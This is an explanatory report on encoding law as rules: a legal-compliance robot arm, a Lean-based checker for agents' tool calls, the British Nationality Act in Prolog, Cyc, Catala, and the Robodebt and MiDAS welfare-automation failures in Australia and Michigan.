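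A planner, not a language model, generates possible pushes. A neural network called a world model then predicts the result of each push from a camera image. Probes, small models trained to read information from the network's internal state, extract the cube's position and the colour of the sign. A rule engine for defeasible deontic logic, the logic of duties with exceptions, works out what the law requires. The planner then removes any push that it predicts will break the law.

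Waldner and colleagues compared three ways of treating a predicted violation, with 400 trials each.

| Treatment of a predicted violation | Cube reached its goal | Cube stayed out of forbidden cells |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 99.8% | about 11% |
| Count it as a cost | 95.8% | about 45% |
| Remove the action | 66.2% | 64.7% |

Removing illegal actions made the arm obey the law nearly six times as often, but a third of its tasks failed. Most of these failures happened because the arm broke the law by accident, not because it obeyed the law. After a violation, the sign turned red and the rules made the arm stop. When the planner treated an extra four centimetres around the cube as occupied, compliance rose to 88.7% and more tasks succeeded.

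The robot arm also responded to changes in the law. It pushed the cube into the centre in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have when the law forbade this, and in 53.5% when the law allowed it. Each legal decision took 16.6 milliseconds, compared with about 12.5 seconds to plan an action. Cognizant's *Can We Build the Law Into How Robots Act?* (2026) therefore attributes the difficulty to the information that enters and leaves the rule engine.

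The information given to the rules is unreliable because the world model and probes misjudge where the cube will be. Their average error was 3.1 centimetres, about a quarter of a cell, and one error in a hundred exceeded 19 centimetres. With perfect information about the cube's position, the same rules and planner achieved 93% compliance. The errors also triggered duties that should not have applied. One rule requires the arm to move the cube out of the centre after a violation. It was triggered 129 times, and in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre.

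The engine outputs a verdict such as "not in the centre cell", which an engineer has to turn into a physical limit. The limit could apply to the cube's midpoint or to its whole area, and to its entire path or only to where it comes to rest. When Waldner and colleagues scored the same trials under these readings, compliance ranged from 65.5% to 97.8%. A legislator would probably not notice this choice. Waldner and colleagues propose publishing each rule together with the physical test its drafters had in mind.

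### Customer-service agents and their database

A model's proposal is easier to check when it is already written in a formal language. AI customer service agents act through tool calls, which are structured commands, such as one to refund a certain order to a certain card. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checks each call before it runs, using 45 rules written in Lean. A language model drafted the rules and people corrected them. The facts come from the company's database, so an agent cannot get a refund approved just by claiming that the customer owns the order.

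The test covered retail, airline and telecom tasks with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters. Without the guard, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed a record, in 28 of 1,390 conversations. With it, they made none. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when the guard only blocked forbidden calls, and to 70.9% when it also identified the broken rule for the agent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. This is a much better trade-off than Amazon's checker offers, probably because the guard does not have to translate prose.

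Lean can also sometimes repair a refused call by searching for a similar one and proving that the rules allow it. It found a permitted alternative for 88 of the 252 refusals caused by a wrong value in the call, usually by sending a refund to the original payment method. Sankar and colleagues ran this search on records of finished conversations, so they have not yet shown that it helps an agent complete its task.

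The guard checks every tool call, but it enforces only the parts of each company policy that concern tool calls. A language-model judge compared the conversations with the full policies and found violations in 9.7% of conversations without the guard and 6.5% with it. Some of the violations reported with the guard were the judge's errors, and others concerned requirements that nobody had formalised. For example, the guard can't catch an agent telling a customer the wrong refund deadline, because that involves no tool call.

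## Rule-based systems in use, from expert systems to tax and benefits

Most of these checkers supervised a neural network that proposed the answer or predicted the effect of an action. For more than forty years, people have also built systems that draw every conclusion from handwritten rules, which is the design that would replace a language model. Some were only used in research, while others have calculated taxes and benefits for millions of people.

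### The British Nationality Act in Prolog

In 1983 a group at Imperial College London translated most of the British Nationality Act 1981 into Prolog. *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) explains that they chose the Act because it was controversial, fairly self-contained and too new to have any case law. Fariba Sadri, then a student, wrote about 500 rules in two months without help from a lawyer, covering roughly 50 of the Act's 73 pages.

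Section 1 makes a person born in the United Kingdom a citizen if the father or mother is a citizen or is settled there at the time. The programmers first wrote this rule in only a few lines, but later sections kept forcing them to change it. The Act counts a man as the father of his legitimate children only, and section 47 lets a child become legitimate when the parents marry after the birth. The programmers therefore had to replace "is a parent of" with "is a parent of, on this date" in every rule that used it. Once the program had hundreds of rules, how easy it was to make a change depended largely on luck. Sergot and colleagues saw no alternative to trial and error, because no rigorous method can show that a set of rules matches its statute.

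The provision on abandoned babies was among the hardest to encode. The Act treats a newborn found abandoned in the country as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, Prolog cannot prove that the baby has a qualifying parent. A simple encoding therefore concludes that the baby has none, takes this as proof of the contrary and refuses citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do. In the repaired version, a baby with an unknown parent becomes a citizen, and the program checks the parents' status only if both have been identified. The work also showed that the Act has no provision for cases where someone later identifies the parents and neither qualified, which removes the reason for the child's citizenship.

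The program leaves some legal questions to its user. It has no definition of "good character" or "reasonable excuse", so it can conclude only that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. Where a minister may extend a time limit from twelve months to six years in special circumstances, the rule requires only that the minister has decided to do so. In a sample session, a user asking whether Peter is British has to state whether his father had the right of abode under the Immigration Act 1971, a question many people would need a lawyer to answer.

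By December 1983, Sergot and colleagues had about 150 of the rules running on a small computer. They never meant to build a working system, and they tested the program on only a limited number of cases. COHUBICOL's *The British Nationality Act as a logic program (Sergot et al. 1986)* describes the program as a proof of concept. The project showed that one person can encode a statute of this kind quickly, but it did not show that the encoding was correct. At Sadri's pace, one person would need about 12 years to encode the 3,500 pages of the French tax code, not counting the time for a lawyer to check the result. A tax authority could easily afford that, but it would also have to revise the rules whenever the law changed.

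### Cyc and the cost of common sense

Sergot and colleagues pointed out that their task was easier than building most expert systems, because the law was already written down and they didn't have to extract it from experts. Doug Lenat, an American computer scientist, took on the harder task in 1984 with Cyc, a project to give computers common sense. He worked on it until he died in 2023. Liu judges in *Cyc* that the project failed after 40 years, 30 million rules, $200 million and 2,000 person-years of work.

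Lenat had earlier written programs that made discoveries by applying rules of thumb. According to Liu's essay, they did well at first but stalled once they had used up their initial rules. Lenat concluded that a program needs a large store of ordinary knowledge before it can keep learning. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples of this knowledge: you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Writers leave such facts out of books because readers already know them, so Cyc's staff entered them by hand. Lenat predicted that once Cyc held enough of this knowledge, it would learn the rest by reading.

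| | Rules or assertions | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Lenat's estimate in 1986 of what Cyc would need | at least 250,000 | at least 1,000 |
| Cyc in 1995 | about 1 million | about 100 |
| Cyc in Liu's account | about 30 million | about 2,000 |

In 1986 Lenat thought that Cyc would probably need twice his minimum estimates of labour and rules. He was about right on the labour, but Cyc ended up with at least 60 times as many rules as he expected, although the units are not quite the same. Each rule cost only about $7, so a statute's worth would cost a few thousand dollars, but nobody could tell how many rules Cyc would need.

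Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system for detecting insider dealing. The system used an organisational chart to work out that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier, and inferred that they knew each other. An investigator could check that inference in seconds. Lenat had expected Cyc to learn by reading, but its staff still interviewed experts and read documents to add the knowledge it lacked for each new customer. The insider-dealing example comes from the company, and one success does not show how often the system was right.

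People who have studied Cyc disagree about why it never became general. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, admires the project but thinks it showed that logic alone is not enough to represent the world. Wolfram never managed to use Cyc, and his own company sells a different way of representing knowledge. Liu partly blames the secrecy and insularity of Lenat's company, Cycorp. Secrecy is a good explanation for the lack of evidence about what Cyc could do, but a weaker one for Cyc's lack of ability, since Cycorp's staff could have shown a breakthrough if they had one. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, places Lenat far ahead of others in symbolic AI but has long argued for combining symbolic AI with neural networks. Nobody can test these explanations against each other, because Cyc is the only project of its size.

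Language models have since undermined Lenat's assumption that common sense was largely missing from texts. Models trained mostly on text can easily explain why half a table is not a table, so the texts must have contained that knowledge indirectly, in stories and instructions that make sense only if it is true. This weakens the case for entering common sense by hand, but it does much less to weaken the case for encoding a tax code, whose exact wording matters and is already written down.

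Some companies still take the older approach. In 2026, Reliath and others announced reasoning systems that do not use language models. Given Cyc's history, it is worth asking such companies how their systems perform on questions they did not choose, and how many hours of expert work each new subject requires.

### Tax software, OpenFisca and Catala

Commercial tax programs are probably the most successful rule-based systems in law. They work under much the same conditions as the nationality program. The tax authority has turned the statute into forms, and the user supplies the facts and decides the vague questions. For example, American law lets a business deduct "ordinary and necessary" expenses. A program can add up the expenses a user enters, but the user decides whether a conference in Hawaii qualifies.

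Boven and colleagues think tax law is well suited to being encoded as rules because it consists largely of calculation and contains fewer open-textured terms than other fields of law. They mention two Dutch initiatives that do this, RegelRecht and Regelspraak, and note that Dutch private law remains largely unexplored.

Even in tax and benefits, the code tends to diverge from the law. *CUTECat* (2024) explains that statutes keep exceptions separate from the general rule, but most programming languages have no easy way to do this, so programmers rearrange the rules. Lawyers then find the code hard to follow, and when the law changes, programmers cannot easily tell which lines to change. The Catala language lets them keep each exception separate.

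To test the language, *Catala* encodes the whole calculation of French family benefits, which depend mainly on the number of dependent children. The rules come from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and various executive orders, and the program has about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Lorenzo and colleagues report that work in Catala takes several hours per section. At that rate, 27 articles would take a few weeks. The rule missing from OpenFisca, the other encoding of French law, was found by reading OpenFisca's code closely. Reading code is slower than comparing results, but it can reveal mistakes in cases that nobody thought to test.

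Catala's design prevents some common mistakes. For example, it uses exact numbers, while most languages store many decimal fractions only approximately, which can leave a total a cent out. But a Catala program can still crash. If a rule divides an allowance equally among the children in a household, the program would try to divide by zero when there are none.

*CUTECat* searches for such cases using concolic execution. It runs the program on one case, records every condition the program tests, and uses a solver to find a case that takes a different path. Starting from Ana's income of 1,400, for instance, the solver could produce a claimant who earns 1,501 and then a student without a child. This can find crashes without a lawyer's help, but a lawyer still has to judge whether the amounts are right in the cases that don't crash.

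### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government used an automated scheme to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. The public called it Robodebt. Under the Social Security Act, a person's benefit depends on their actual income in each fortnight, so that people get help during periods when they earn nothing. The tax office had only the total that each employer had paid over a period of up to a year. The program divided this total evenly among the fortnights in that period and compared the result with what the person had declared.

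Suppose Carla earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the next 13. She truthfully declared that she was earning nothing. Her employer reported A$26,000 for the year. The program spread this over 26 fortnights and concluded that she had earned A$1,000 in every fortnight in which she claimed. In Prolog, the difference between the Act and the program would look like this:

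```
% The Act
income(P, Fortnight, I) :- earned(P, Fortnight, I).

% Robodebt, if nobody supplied better figures
income(P, Fortnight, I) :- employer_total(P, Total, N), I is Total / N.
```

Both rules run without error, and a solver would find no contradiction in either. They give the same result only for someone who earned the same amount in every fortnight of the period. The legislation was sound, and the main fault was in the encoding, which replaced the Act's test with a different one.

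That replacement was not a programming error. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the overview from the findings of the Royal Commission that investigated the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the Act, and ministers heard in early 2015 that the scheme would need new legislation. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change.

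The scheme also shifted the burden of proof from officials to recipients. Officials had compared tax and benefit records for years, but had treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year and, where necessary, asked employers for exact dates. Robodebt sent out 20,000 notices a week and left recipients to disprove the figures, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. In the 2015 trials, only about 40% of people responded.

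By late January 2017 the online system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through it. Some of them had logged in and correctly confirmed their total income for the year, but nobody had warned them that the program would then average it. In other cases, the program deleted income that people had declared, or counted the same earnings twice because it failed to match an employer's name.

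People could appeal, but a successful appeal changed little for anyone else. Several tribunal members set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a given fortnight. The department corrected those cases but continued to use averaging in others. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other recipients were unlikely to hear of them. In 2018 the other department involved asked a law firm for advice, and the firm's draft concluded that averaging was not permissible. Officials neither had the draft finalised nor acted on it. The government stopped relying on averages alone only in November 2019, after two recipients had taken it to the Federal Court.

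The Commonwealth Ombudsman had already used its power to inspect the scheme's business rules, and concluded in April 2017 that they "accurately capture[d] the legislative and policy requirements". After the department insisted that the law allowed averaging, the Ombudsman chose not to question this in the report. Being able to inspect the rules therefore protected nobody, and ministers cited the report for the next two years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

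Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) gives slightly lower figures of A$1.751 billion written off and A$746 million repaid. The government also agreed to pay A$112 million to settle a class action. The Commission recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review and make their business rules available to independent experts. It also suggested a body to audit automated decisions. Independent scrutiny matters most here, because the Ombudsman's review had relied on the department's own account of the law.

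### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a program called MiDAS to find and punish benefit fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. It ran on what the agency called logic trees, branching sets of if-then rules. The agency wrote them and a contractor turned them into software, as the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes. When an employer's records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, had committed fraud as far as the program was concerned:

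```
fraud(P) :- discrepancy(P), \+ replied_in_time(P).
```

The Michigan program found that claimants had knowingly and intentionally misled the agency, but it could not determine what anyone intended. Ben lost his heating allowance because his file lacked a fact in his favour, whereas the Michigan program treated a missing reply as proof of guilt. Certain multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant indicated that any false information was unintentional.

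Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud case against her in May 2014, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account, but she no longer read the agency's messages because she was no longer claiming. A year later the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a penalty of $28,380, four times that amount. It reconsidered her case in 2017, after a court approved a settlement requiring the state to review fraud findings like hers.

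*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the results of the review, which covered every fraud finding from those two years that the claimant had not appealed.

| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then staff | 22,589 | 44% |
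| All cases | 62,784 | about 70% |

The best-known figure is higher. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that the system was wrong 93% of the time. That figure comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, of which the state reversed 20,965, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). In most of the reversed cases, the agency found no intent to defraud but still believed that it had overpaid the claimant.

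Even with staff involved, the reversal rate was 44%. One reason is that staff applied the same logic trees, so a person who followed them correctly would also find fraud whenever a claimant failed to reply. The gap between 85% and 44% does not measure how much staff helped, because the cases that reached them may have been stronger to begin with.

The facts used in decisions were often as unreliable as the rules. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread income over fortnights. This practice accounted for 72% of the first 6,872 reversals among cases with staff involvement, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The US Department of Labor later disallowed the practice. Government Technology reports that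 records also suggested a fault in moving data from the agency's 30-year-old mainframe, which officials would neither confirm nor deny.

Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the accusation only after the deadline. The agency sent two notices with the same title and form number but different contents, and neither gave the agency's reasons for believing the claimant had acted deliberately. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan later found that the forms did not adequately notify people that they were accused of fraud. The agency's consultants had recommended that it use a clearer questionnaire and have an examiner review each decision the program proposed. The agency adopted neither recommendation for the cases it fully automated.

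Michigan refunded more than $20.8 million and passed a law against finding fraud solely because a computer has detected a discrepancy. But in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (Sutton, 2023), a federal appeals court ruled in favour of two of the agency's supervisors because the four remaining claimants had not shown that the procedures in their cases violated clearly established law.

### Why the surviving systems are a selected sample

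Robodebt and MiDAS would both have passed the first test of accountability, that the same input gives the same output. Consistency did not make them lawful, and it repeated each mistake for everyone in the same position, but it also made the mistakes easier to undo. Once the Australian government conceded that averaging could not prove a debt, it could look for every debt based on an average. If thousands of officials had each misjudged cases in their own way, or a language model had varied between cases, someone would have had to reopen each file to find out what went wrong.

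Case histories are good evidence of how a system can fail, but not of how often such systems do. Robodebt and MiDAS are well known because people sued and governments investigated, while a program that calculates benefits correctly seldom makes the news. The histories also don't compare the program with the same agency working without it. In the year to September 2016, after Michigan had stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone, administrative judges still reversed or changed 41% of the agency's decisions that came before them. The share among all decisions was probably lower, since people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong, but the figure is still a reason not to assume that caseworkers would have got nearly everything right.

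The successful systems are also a selected sample, because companies and agencies encode the areas of law that suit it, those with many calculations, few vague terms and enough users to pay for maintenance. The rules in tax software fit that description, and so do the billing contracts that Delos AI has run through its rule engine for more than a year. Teams that try harder areas of law may give up early, and few people publish an account of a program they abandoned. The accuracy of the remaining systems is therefore weak evidence of how well rules would work for asylum claims or child custody.

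Long use does not prove that a system is correct either. Besides Robodebt, Australia used another unlawful method, called income apportionment, to assign people's pay to benefit periods. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) reports that it produced A$4.31 billion in unlawful debts and affected almost three million people. The median debt was A$330, and people had owed their debts for 19 years on average. A person may well pay a debt that small without asking how the agency calculated it.

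A low number of complaints is equally weak evidence that a system is accurate. In Michigan, appeals settled 4,955 of the fraud cases. Another 62,784 were not appealed, and the state later reversed about 70% of those findings. An agency that waited for appeals would have missed almost all of these mistakes. It could have found them within weeks by having staff check a few hundred randomly chosen decisions against the statute and the claimants' weekly wages.
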